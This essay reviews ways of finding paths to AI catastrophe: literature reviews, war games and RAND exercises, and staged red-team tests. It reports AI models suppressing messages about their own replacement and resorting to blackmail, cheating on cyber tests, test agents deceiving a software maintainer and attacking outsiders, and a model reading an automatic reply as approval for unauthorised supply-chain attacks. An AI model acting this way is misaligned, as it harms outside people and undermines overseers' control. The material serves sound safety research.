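The best count of academic work on AI and existential risk comes from Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), technology-assessment researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the University of Fribourg. They searched two large databases of academic publications and narrowed 233 results to 81 peer-reviewed papers, and at least two of them read each paper. They looked for the material, institutional and economic conditions in which an uncontrollable AI system was supposed to arise, and found that almost none of the papers adequately addressed any of them. Most papers treated AI as a separate agent whose abilities simply keep growing.

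This supports the criticism more strongly than the few examples Convergence Analysis gave, but the search probably exaggerates the result. The search terms included "rogue AI" and "uncontrollable AI", which favour papers about AI as an independent agent over papers about markets or states. The search also covered only peer-reviewed work up to September 2024, which excludes Christiano's online essay and everything published later, including *AI 2027* and *Gradual Disempowerment*. The omission seems to be common in the academic literature but much less common in the most discussed scenarios.

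One of the exceptions that Bareis and colleagues found complicates the criticism. The philosopher David Thorstad wrote about resource shortages and the physical limits of chips, which could keep AI from becoming so powerful in the first place. Adding missing context can reveal such constraints as well as the additional ways for things to go wrong that critics often expect. A scenario that includes companies racing each other but omits the limits on their growth makes the danger look greater than it is.

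### Can anyone check the political steps?

Political claims in a scenario can be too vague to check. For example, "Competition leads companies to neglect safety" fits almost any future. A checkable claim would specify what has to happen, by when, and what would count against it. All four scenarios in the table include some checkable claims, but the catastrophe doesn't depend on most of them.

| Scenario | What drives the harm | Easier to check | Harder to check |
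| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belfer Center pre-mortem | Attackers, helped by the mistakes of developers, distributors and governments | How far open-weight models trail closed ones | Whether a model's safeguards were already poor before an attack |
| *AI 2027* | AI that automates research, during a race with China | Dated test scores and contracts | Whether fear of a rival makes officials accept a model they distrust |
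| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Competition that replaces people | How much of national income goes to wages | Whether institutions serve people because they need their work |
| Kasirzadeh's accumulative path | Many smaller harms that interact | How often each harm occurs | How large a shock a society could still survive |

The slow scenarios are the hardest to disprove. A fall in the share of income that goes to wages would fit gradual disempowerment, but if the share rose, a defender could say that the process has not started yet. A fall could also have other causes, such as weaker trade unions. Kulveit and colleagues could make the theory easier to disprove by predicting a relationship, for example that governments which come to rely less on taxes from wages will become less responsive to voters than similar governments that don't. Researchers could begin to test that with existing data on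 countries that discovered oil.

The nearest available evidence for the political steps in *AI 2027* is how people behave when they play the roles, or how governments have behaved in earlier arms races. Such evidence could show whether the committee's choice is plausible, but not how often real officials with a real AI system would make it.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues from a sceptical position for examining the actual pathways to catastrophe and the assumptions behind probability estimates. Its two writers have spent much of their careers disputing predictions of environmental catastrophe and claim no expertise in AI. They expect that new risks will usually resemble old ones, and that the remedies will be less sweeping than either side supposes. That is a reasonable starting guess, but it gives little help with a path that has no close precedent.

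### How fast AI spreads

The most developed case against fast scenarios comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI does good or harm mainly once people deploy it, and that deployment takes decades where mistakes have serious consequences. They had earlier examined about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour, such as estimating whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. A tool for detecting sepsis shows why hospitals are careful. It did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. They add that 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

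The AI Futures Project replies that the least cautious users determine how fast AI is adopted. It cites a survey in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for a hospital to approve a product, and another in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. These figures show that AI can enter cautious professions through individual staff. They don't refute the point about working hours, because the first survey counts a doctor who asks one question a month the same as one who asks fifty a day.

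A stronger argument in the reply is that the scenario in *AI 2027* depends mainly on adoption by the AI companies themselves, and then by government and the military. AI companies know how to use their own models and face little regulation when they do so internally. Slow adoption in hospitals would not stop AI research from speeding up inside a few companies. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that automated research would bring such a jump in progress. They expect AI's role in research to grow gradually, and think a field that already publishes enormous numbers of papers may still struggle to replace its central ideas. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about what happens inside the companies, and adoption figures from the rest of the economy cannot settle that.

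Diffusion matters more for the other scenarios. Gradual disempowerment requires AI to replace people across the economy and the state. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the risk of serious mistakes slows adoption, this replacement will take decades longer and leave more time to respond. A terrorist attack, however, requires only one group to adopt AI, and that group would not need a regulator's approval.

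Their essay also supports part of the omission criticism. A model that sees only one email often cannot tell whether it is helping with marketing or fraud, so they say the best defences against fraudulent email are outside the model, in filters, browsers and staff training. A scenario that ended with the model's answer would leave out these defences. The AI Futures Project accepts such defences for AI that people can still control, but expects them to fail against systems much more capable than people.

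### Speculative risk

Narayanan and Kapoor also call some risks speculative, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and further research could settle the matter. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course or not, and better measurements resolved the question. They contrast this with nuclear war, where the uncertainty is about how events will unfold. They count catastrophe from an AI system with the wrong goals as speculative, and argue that estimates of its probability are not based on similar past cases or a precise model.

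The AI Futures Project takes this as advice to give such risks low priority, although it concedes that the essay doesn't explicitly recommend this. It objects first that nobody has an objective probability for nuclear war either. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. That is a fair reply to the complaint about ungrounded numbers, but it doesn't remove the distinction, because forecasters across that range all agree that the risk is above zero.

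The distinction has less effect on what to do than it seems. Suppose one risk is known to be 10%, while another is equally likely to be 0% or 20%. The chance of catastrophe is 10% in both cases, so someone who has to act today has the same reason to prepare for either. Research could reveal which figure is right for the second risk, which makes researching it more valuable. That value would justify waiting only if the answer were likely to arrive in time to act.

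The AI Futures Project makes a similar point with the Covid-19 pandemic. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described a split between people who extrapolated the growth in cases and people who relied on the fact that very bad scenarios seldom happen. The second group thought predictions of a global disaster rested on too many unproven assumptions. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that some scares came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910. The pandemic shows that waiting for proof can be harmful, though one well-chosen example cannot establish how often speculative warnings turn out to be right.

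### When an imagined "if" becomes a fact

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann raised a different objection in 2007, about nanotechnology. He noticed that ethical debates often begin with a conditional, such as "if we could one day enhance the brain", and then move to a problem that demands attention now. People end up treating the imagined technology as if it were on its way, and give less attention to real problems. Bareis and colleagues apply this objection to AI, using Nordmann's phrase "radical foreshortening of the conditional". They add that public attention is limited, so time spent on a distant catastrophe can't go to present harms such as the concentration of power in a few technology companies.

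Kilian opens his paper with an anecdote that shows how easily a hypothetical scenario can be mistaken for a real event. In May 2023 a US Air Force colonel described a simulation in which a drone trained to attack missile sites attacked its operator, who had been preventing it from reaching its goal. News outlets reported that the test had taken place. The colonel then said he had misspoken and that it was a thought experiment the Air Force had never run.

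The mistake can be stated as arithmetic:

P(catastrophe) = P(if) × P(catastrophe | if)

Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI systems come to run their own development, and a 50% chance of catastrophe if they do. The chance of catastrophe by this route is then 5%. Nordmann's objection applies fully to someone who forgets the first factor and behaves as if the chance were 50%. It has less force against someone who remembers that the chance is 5% and thinks that is high enough to deserve serious preparation.

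Bareis and colleagues would not accept that defence, because they think a precise probability for an unprecedented event gives the person stating it more authority than the evidence supports. They want writers to start from strong premises about the present. They found several missing from the starting conditions of the papers they reviewed, including the international conflict over chips, the concentration of AI infrastructure and financial bubbles. *AI 2027* includes the first two, and both make its race more dangerous. It does not include a financial crash, which could have slowed the race by cutting off OpenBrain's funding.

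## Tabletop exercises and war games

The organisers of a tabletop exercise put people in the place of decision-makers and watch what they choose. This can help answer questions that a writer can only guess at, such as whether officials who fear falling behind China would keep using an AI system they distrust, as they do in one ending of *AI 2027*. A war game is similar but has opposing sides, so each player also has to deal with people with different goals. Exercises on AI often combine the two.

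### How a game runs

Suppose an agency turns the payments case into a game for four people. They play the developer's chief executive, the contractor's project manager, the head of the regulator and the rival company's chief executive.

1. *Starting position.* All four read the same briefing. The developer plans to launch its agent in twelve weeks and has hired the contractor to test it first.
2. *Hidden information.* Each player also gets a private card. The contractor learns that her firm will go bankrupt if it loses this contract. The regulator learns that a minister wants to cut the budget of any agency that delays a launch.
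3. *Timed events.* After twenty minutes, the organisers hand out a news report that the rival's next model is nearly ready.
4. *Moves and rulings.* The players negotiate, in private if they like, and each writes down a move. A referee decides what follows, sometimes by rolling dice. If the contractor sets up the test in two days, the referee might give her a one-in-five chance of a wrong network setting.
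5. *Debrief.* The players show their cards, explain their choices and work out how they reached the outcome.

In such a game, the developer might bring the launch forward, and the contractor might accept a two-day set-up without mentioning that she needs two weeks. The regulator, who doesn't want to cause a delay, asks the contractor for a letter instead of visiting the site. She writes that the machine is isolated because she has too much to lose by writing anything else. The organisers wrote the cards but didn't plan the letter, which came about because the contractor was hiding a problem and the regulator preferred not to check.

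If each of four players has three options in every round, a three-round game can unfold in 531,441 ways. A single author could write any of these sequences, but would have to work out each person's reasoning while knowing what all the others know. Players avoid this problem because each sees only part of the situation. *Rehearsing the Future*, an online essay about tabletop exercises, uses the term "emergent effects" for outcomes that arise from many decisions together and often grow out of proportion to any one of them.

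Games are less good at revealing the technical links in a failure path. Players can surprise the organisers with a lie or an alliance, but the referee has to decide how the network and the AI agent behave. If the referee doesn't know that hurried contractors tend to leave connections open, the connection in the game stays closed and the accident never happens.

### Games about a race

The best-documented game about competition in AI is Intelligence Rising. It began in 2018 as a free-form scenario exercise, and its designers gave it firmer rules in 2019. Players act for states, such as the United States and China, and for developers, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. All of them are trying to build AI powerful enough to transform society. According to *Intelligence Rising*, an account by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, researchers from Cambridge, Oxford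 and Wichita State designed the game so that decision-makers could test their assumptions. The game now has five versions, including an online role-playing game and an educational board game.

Facilitators of the game later reviewed 43 sessions held over four years. They found that races between the players were destabilising, that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation, and that companies' interests were hard to reconcile with those of their countries. They also saw AI capabilities change the situation quickly and drastically.

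This game includes the politics that an exercise starting at the model would leave out. But its finding about races is weaker than 43 sessions might suggest, because the game sets every side the same goal, and repeating it can't show whether they would race without that goal. The friction between companies and governments is more informative, since an American company and the American government could have chosen to work together. The findings also come from the facilitators' experience of the games, and facilitators may remember a dramatic collapse better than successful diplomacy.

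The AI Futures Project also runs games in which one person plays the AI. That player draws the AI's goals from a set that includes some compatible with human goals, some opposed to them and some that mix the two. The other players can represent governments, AI companies and people who work on AI safety.

One participant has described two such games. In the first, the US government was unusually competent and worried about AI, and it led an international agreement to pause development. The humans won easily. In the second, China's leaders were the competent and worried ones, everyone else behaved as the players expected them to in reality, and the AIs won easily. The participant attributes the difference to China having much less leverage than the United States.

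The main difference between the games was political. Testing only the AI model would not reveal that the outcome might depend on which government took the danger seriously. But there was only one game of each kind, and the AI's goals, which are drawn at random, can also differ between games. An AI with friendlier goals would make any government look competent.

### RAND's "Day After" exercises

RAND, where Herman Kahn wrote his scenarios, uses a shorter format. Ten to sixteen people meet for two hours without preparation. They usually play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president, with a facilitator as the national security adviser. The players hear about a crisis, discuss what to recommend, and then receive an update that usually makes things worse. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and the players assume that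 technology and world politics have otherwise changed little.

This version has no opposing sides, so no opponent can surprise the players. Runs differ in how the committee understands the crisis and what it wants to do. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the number of simulations so far in the hundreds. Three reports with the main title *Infinite Potential* cover 20 of them.

| Scenario | Runs | Crisis | What the players' advice depended on |
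| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure turns out to be the work of uncontrolled AI agents | Who was behind the attack |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months, then a US company claims to have reached it and asks for government support | Whether falling behind China or losing control of AI was the greater danger |
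| Viral Uplift | 10 | Someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons | Whether AI changes biological threats completely or only makes existing ones worse |

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency in the most detail. At the start, 26 people have died in Los Angeles and nobody knows who is responsible. If China was behind the attack, the players considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese action elsewhere, for instance around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted China in an international coalition. If an AI agent was acting alone, the players wanted to work with China immediately to close down networks before the agent spread. The government could not do all of this at the same time, so a wrong guess about the attacker could lead it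 to threaten the country whose help it needed most.

That failure path depends on a government's decision, so a technical analysis of the AI agent would be unlikely to include it. The players looked for steps that would be sensible whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also wanted a confidential channel to China, set up before any crisis.

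In every run, the players wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could. Many robots and vehicles come from abroad, the companies that operate them would have to cooperate, and a software-controlled off switch might fail once the software was compromised. Some players therefore suggested building physical off switches into the machines. In the groups that discussed the public, some players thought civilians might help by destroying dangerous robots, while others objected that people might smash the equipment needed for recovery.

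All four groups wanted to coordinate with companies and other countries after learning about the AI agents, but only one noticed that the agents might already have compromised the telephone and data networks these plans relied on. Losing the networks would be a common cause of failure, because it would hamper the shutdowns, the diplomacy and the messages to the public at the same time. Because only one group raised the problem, the exercise also shows the benefit of running a scenario more than once.

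The Two Moonshots exercise comes closest to the political judgement in *AI 2027*. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended slowing China's progress or speeding up America's. Players who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage also favoured a more aggressive response, which would require bypassing the government's usual procedures.

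These results make the committee's choice in *AI 2027* more plausible, because some of the players did put the race first. They don't show how often a real committee would do the same. The players also faced a different question, since nobody gave them evidence that an American model was deceiving its makers and asked whether to switch it off.

Viral Uplift had 119 participants across its ten runs. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance, so that the country would notice an outbreak early. They also debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Surveillance also helps against natural pandemics, so the recommendation is sound even if this scenario never happens. For the same reason, it is little evidence that the exercise found a danger specific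 to AI.

### Rehearsing the response

Most of these exercises begin after something has already gone wrong. The players have to decide what to do next, and how the accident happened matters mainly if it affects their decision. A search for causes, such as a fault tree analysis, works backward from the harm to the events that had to come before it. In some runs, RAND adds a step in which the players consider what someone could have done beforehand to prevent the crisis or limit the damage. That step is the closest the format comes to looking for structural causes.

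Governments have mostly published less about their exercises than RAND has. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reported that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held an exercise with companies at Microsoft's offices in Virginia in June 2024. An official said that it dealt with threats "we are seeing now", but the agency did not disclose the simulated incident. Such secrecy is normal and may keep useful details from attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the participants found anything.

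In spring 2025, the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister, held a full-day exercise with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian research institute. The exercise covered several possible futures for AI and national security. CIGI's resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, urges governments to assess the most challenging of these futures immediately, though it calls its findings preliminary.

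The Axios article *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, October 2026) reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophe. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet or even power and water. It could start with a swarm of AI agents escaping from a company's internal tests, or with an attacker finding an unexpected use for an available model. Many people in the industry told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

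The planners focus mainly on the political reaction. They assume that Democrats, strengthened by the midterm elections, would move quickly to shut AI down. They also expect difficulties, such as a Congress that understands little about AI, an economy that depends on building AI infrastructure, and the open-weight models already in circulation. The planning includes red-teaming for worst cases, but most of the effort goes into educating members of Congress. The executives know that regulation cannot pass now, but they want to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster.

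Anthropic declined to comment. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company holds "preparedness exercises where teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios". The spokesperson said the scenarios are "not treated as inevitable" and help the company prepare for different circumstances, but neither confirmed nor denied that the exercises deal with a political revolt.

Such a rehearsal can also reveal failure paths that the response itself creates. For example, suddenly switching off AI services could disable a hospital or bank that relies on them. RAND's players had similar concerns about emergency measures and asked for more analysis of their economic and social effects. But an AI company has a financial interest in concluding that a shutdown would do more harm than good, so people with no stake in the company should play the same scenario before anyone relies on that conclusion.

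The companies are also unusually well placed to search for causes, because their staff know when a launch date moved, who approved a test and which warnings went unanswered. In a premortem on the escaped swarm, they would explain how their own decisions had contributed to the escape. The planning that Curi describes is mostly about what Congress would do afterwards, and that part won't help prevent an escape.

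### What the organisers decide before anyone plays

Exercises bring in rivalry, budgets and public anger, which a fault tree for an AI model would probably leave out. But organisers largely control which of these appear. In Robot Insurgency, every player sat on the same government committee, so nobody played an AI company, a foreign leader or an angry crowd. Only two of the four groups chose to discuss how the public would react, whereas the companies' planners made public anger central. This difference probably reflects who took part more than how the public would behave.

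The organisers often choose the crisis as well. Smith and colleagues say they emphasised loss of control over AI because experts regularly discuss it and consider the potential harm very large. That is a good reason to prepare for it, but it means the organisers had identified the main danger before the first game. Players might have wondered whether a company had rushed its tests, but they could not discover how the agents had got loose, because the briefing started with the attack and the rest of the world was to stay much as it was.

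The choice of players matters too. Across the four runs, 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. In the third run, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts and none had ever held one of the top positions they were discussing, while everyone in the fourth run came from government. A junior analyst may well think of something a former deputy secretary would miss, but is a less reliable guide to what a deputy secretary would do.

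No published account of these exercises appears to identify a failure path that players discovered and a later event confirmed. AI agents did break into real organisations in 2026, several months after the Robot Insurgency report came out, but the organisers had written this kind of attack into the scenario, so the players did not discover it. The group that worried about communications has a better claim to a discovery, but armed forces have long planned for the loss of their communications, so at most the application to AI agents was new.

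Organisers could make discoveries easier to recognise with little effort. Before a game, they could write down every path they expect and seal the list. Afterwards, they could publish any paths the players found that were not on it, with the date. Without such a list, nobody can tell whether the players thought of a path themselves or followed hints in the briefing.

### Comparing repeated games

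Repeating a game makes it more likely that somebody will think of an unusual failure path. Suppose one group in twenty would come up with a particular path. Four runs have a 19% chance of producing it at least once, ten have a 40% chance, and 43 have an 89% chance. However, more runs won't help if the rules or the choice of roles make the path impossible.

A few runs are weak evidence of how common a reaction is. All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted to cooperate with China against the AI agents, but if only half of all such groups would want that, all four would still want it about 6% of the time. The organisers also made small changes between runs to sharpen the discussion, so the groups played slightly different games.

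Repeated games would be most useful if the organisers deliberately changed one condition between runs. Smith and colleagues plan something close to this. In future runs, they may give players a way to identify the attacker quickly, or a country with better-protected infrastructure, and see whether it helps. Girven, who co-wrote the Viral Uplift report, expects RAND to eventually combine the lessons from different scenarios.

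Such a trial needs many groups. Suppose that seven out of ten groups recommend military preparations against China when they cannot identify the attacker, and only three out of ten do so when they can. If identifying the attacker made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 18% of the time. With 20 groups in each condition and the same proportions, that probability falls to about 3%. This would take at least 400 players at RAND's minimum group size, and the organisers would have to assign them at random so that the officials were not all in one condition.

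The same design could test structural causes such as competition. Half the groups could play the payments game with a rival about to launch, and half without one. If the contractor hid the short set-up much more often in the groups with a rival, that would be evidence that competition encourages concealment among people playing by those rules. It would not show how likely an accident is, because the referee chose the one-in-five chance of a wrong setting.

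Language models could make war games easier to repeat. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, presents a platform on which models play open-ended war games, alone or with people. The platform comes from IQT, a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies. Snow Globe could run the payments game a thousand times overnight, but runs by one model would not provide independent opinions. The model may also have been trained on *AI 2027* and reproduce its plot, in which case the repeated runs would only show how familiar the story is. Organisers could check a sample of the automated games against games with people, who get tired, hold grudges and worry about their careers in ways that the model may not reproduce.

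## Red-teaming and staged tests of AI models

In a staged test, researchers put an AI model in an invented situation and observe what it does. Scenario writers, engineers and war-game referees, by contrast, have to guess how an AI system would behave. Each test shows only how one model behaves in one situation.

### How researchers build a staged test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran one of the largest studies of this kind. Its paper, *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), uses 11 invented situations to study when models take actions that people would disapprove of.

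1. *Choose a concern.* A model might try to stop people from replacing it.
2. *Invent a situation.* A company has an AI assistant that decides which workplace messages its chief executive should see. One message recommends getting rid of the assistant.
3. *Give the model a role and tools.* The model plays the assistant and can pass messages on or leave them out.
4. *Run it many times.* A model can respond differently to the same text, so a single run is weak evidence.
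5. *Judge the records.* Another model reads each record and decides whether the assistant suppressed the message. The researchers compared such verdicts with their own and rewrote the judge's instructions until mistakes were rare.
6. *Vary the conditions.* In some runs, for example, the model learns that people will review its choices.

The researchers varied 12 conditions at random, independently of each other, in more than 600,000 runs on 23 models. They then estimated the effect of each condition with a formula for the odds, meaning the chance that the model misbehaves divided by the chance that it doesn't:

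odds = exp(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)

Here *b* is a baseline for one model in one situation, and each *c* is the contribution of one condition. Giving the model a goal multiplied the odds by roughly 1.5, and so did implying that the people around it wanted something else. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a shorter account of the study, describes this as a rate about 1.5 times as high. That is right for rare behaviour, where a rate of 2% becomes about 3%, but a rate of 50% would rise only to 60%.

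Six of the conditions, such as a threat of replacement, were strategic, meaning they should matter to a model with goals of its own. The other six included the date of the scene and explicit instructions not to do anything people would disapprove of. Strategic conditions explained about half of the changes in behaviour, though AISI warns that a different choice of conditions might have given a different split. More capable models tended to react more strongly to a conflict of goals, but there were large differences between models.

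Varying the conditions of a test helps researchers choose between explanations for a model's behavior. If an assistant suppresses a message about its replacement, it may be protecting itself, or the scenario may be so contrived that it would push a model into almost any behavior. If suppression becomes rarer when researchers remove the threat of replacement, that supports the self-protection explanation.

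But the study was not designed to reveal new kinds of failure. The researchers had told the judge what counted as failure in each situation. If the assistant had quietly softened the message before passing it on, a judge asked only about suppression would have missed the change.

### Adjusting a scene until a model fails

Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no misbehaviour in the first versions of their situations and had to change them to produce some. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), one of the best-known staged tests, also relied on such adjustments, which its researchers listed. In that test, models facing replacement chose blackmail without being instructed to, but they could do so only because the scene contained a secret, which its writers must have supplied.

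AISI adapted some of its scenes from Anthropic's. Järviniemi and colleagues describe the behaviour they saw across models as often relatively benign compared with blackmail. That is mildly reassuring, but the scenes and the possible failures were different, so the finding doesn't show how often newer models would blackmail someone in Anthropic's original scene.

Red-teamers can legitimately search until something goes wrong, because one failure proves that the safeguards can fail. But using the scene they found to explain *why* the model failed is a mistake that Järviniemi and colleagues call circular analysis. Suppose a researcher writes 20 versions of a scene with a threat to the model, each with a true failure rate of 5%, and runs each version 20 times. There is a 79% chance that at least one version will show a failure rate of 15% or more. The researcher keeps that version, removes the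 threat and runs it again. The failure rate will probably drop back towards 5%, so the threat will seem to have caused the failures although it had no effect. To reduce this problem, the AISI team tried out its adjustments on random combinations of conditions and randomly chosen models.

### Leaving the failure open

In open-ended red-teaming, testers can leave the kind of harm open, or name the harm and leave open how a model might get there.

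Automated auditing makes it easier to test a model in many situations. With Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, a researcher describes a situation in a few sentences. One model then plays the users and software around the tested model, and another scores the transcript. The first model improvises, so it can introduce events the researcher didn't describe. But the search still starts from the description, so fifty descriptions about deception will mostly lead to tests for deception.

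AISI built a tool on top of Petri to simulate realistic working environments, and used it to test whether models would sabotage AI safety research, a danger it had already named. The tool was meant to make the simulated environments more convincing rather than to widen the search for failures.

Testers can also find unexpected behaviour in the records of tests meant to measure something else. In AISI's cyber tests, a model has to find a hidden string of characters, and each task has clear rules and an intended solution. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in one comparison used shortcuts or did things the rules explicitly prohibited. AISI reviews the records by hand and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has affected its published results. However, reviewers can't know how much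 cheating they missed, and AISI thinks more capable models could find ways to cheat that nobody has foreseen.

### The July runs

The clearest example of an unforeseen failure in a staged test came from a routine comparison of two cyber ranges, the simulated networks that agents try to break into. From 25 to 28 July 2026, some of AISI's test agents acted against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and deceived people to get it approved. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

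AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions in 10 of the 122 runs. The table's breakdown of those 10 runs by model is derived from the report's other figures.

| Model | Runs | Runs with action outside the test | Actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Nine out of 43 is about 21%, but the 43 trials were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity. AISI could easily have seen far fewer or far more actions if that agent had behaved differently.

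AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. This setup created much of the opportunity to deceive strangers, but the test did not call for deceiving them, and AISI says it did not expect anything so severe. The mistaken instructions cannot fully explain the behavior, because some agents with correct instructions behaved the same way.

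AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, and the evaluation team then looked at what the agents had been doing. The test's own measurements had not revealed the problem. If AISI had checked only whether each agent solved the challenge, it might have recorded these runs as ordinary attempts.

The idea of a test agent attacking outsiders was also no longer new. Hugging Face had disclosed a break-in by AI agents earlier in July, and the programmer Simon Willison began his post about AISI's report (Willison, 2026, in *Incident Report*) with "It happened again." AISI could have learned from others some of what it failed to anticipate.

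One cause was organisational. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Earlier in July, AISI had published an exercise in which its engineers used frontier models to look for wrong settings on its research platform. Such a search would probably not have flagged the internet access, because AISI had intended it. Looking for departures from Kaplan's "as planned" scenario can miss a hazard that is part of the plan.

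### Repeating the failure in a simulation

AISI next built a simulation to see whether other models would attack software outside the scope of a test. It used no live systems, and AISI again switched off the cyber filters. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software the target relies on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

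The designers already knew which failure they were looking for. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, they gave Astra a summary of failed earlier attempts before it proposed the attack. The simulation is therefore a test for a known failure, and it is useful because AISI can check each new model for that failure without putting real people at risk. AISI says that earlier incidents are a valuable guide, but that spotting failures no earlier model has shown is still an unsolved problem.

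Astra often asked for permission before it attacked. It received an automatic reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. When AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the test to listed local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated outside targets. This is more worrying than the first result because vague permission can't explain it.

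OpenAI's own tests produced the opposite ranking. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* compares OpenAI's announcement with the outside findings in the same model's documentation.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| AISI: completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack in a simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |

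Both results can be correct, because a model may respect a boundary in one situation and cross it in another. AISI's figure also reflects both willingness and skill, since a weaker model is more likely to fail before completing an attack. Skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because AISI found that Astra also took part in unauthorised attack activity more often. In a simulation OpenAI ran on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Someone choosing the safer model would need to know which test is most like the work the model will do.

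### A network with no planted route

In AISI's Zero Energy test of December 2026, models had to find their own way to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems in a simulated company network. The designers spent five months building the well-protected network and, unlike in earlier tests, did not plant a way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

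This is good evidence that AI models can find failure paths that a system's designers had not thought of. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, AISI says the models found paths that it "did not intentionally place". GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so a company could repeat the search whenever its network changed.

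The result also depended partly on a wrongly configured router, which gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). This mistake makes the test weaker evidence about well-configured networks. The test is still a rather encouraging example of risk identification, because AISI now knows about a weakness that its designers had overlooked.

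In AISI's test, the simulated company had automated protection but no security staff or real users. The models therefore could not find a path that began with an employee's mistake or an alert that staff ignored.

### Companies as scenery

Many staged tests are set in a company, but they usually don't vary the pressures the company is under. In one of AISI's 11 situations, an employee asks an AI assistant to send an email opposing an urgent purchase of AI chips. The urgency may affect the model. But the researchers estimated the effects of 12 conditions, and none was a deadline, a budget cut or a rival's launch, so the study can't show how much any of these pressures contributed.

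At least one study has varied such pressure. Fanatical Futurist (2025) reports that the study, co-led by Udari Madhushani Sehwag of Scale AI, found that fairly realistic pressures such as deadlines dramatically increased misbehaviour. The study was still under peer review at the time. It suggests that researchers can test the effect of at least one organisational condition experimentally.

But a deadline in a model's instructions puts pressure on the model, whereas in the payments case the hurry affects the contractor, who leaves the network connection open before the agent does anything. Researchers can't measure that effect by running the agent on a machine that is already set up, even a million times. They would have to study the people too, for instance by giving some teams two days to prepare a test machine and others two weeks, then counting the open connections. An agent could then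 try to escape from each machine.

The automatic reply in the Astra simulation stood in for a supervisor who is always available and never decides anything. Real supervisors may refuse, or approve without reading because a launch is due. Varying the reply would show how much a more attentive supervisor could reduce the risk.

### When a model recognises the test

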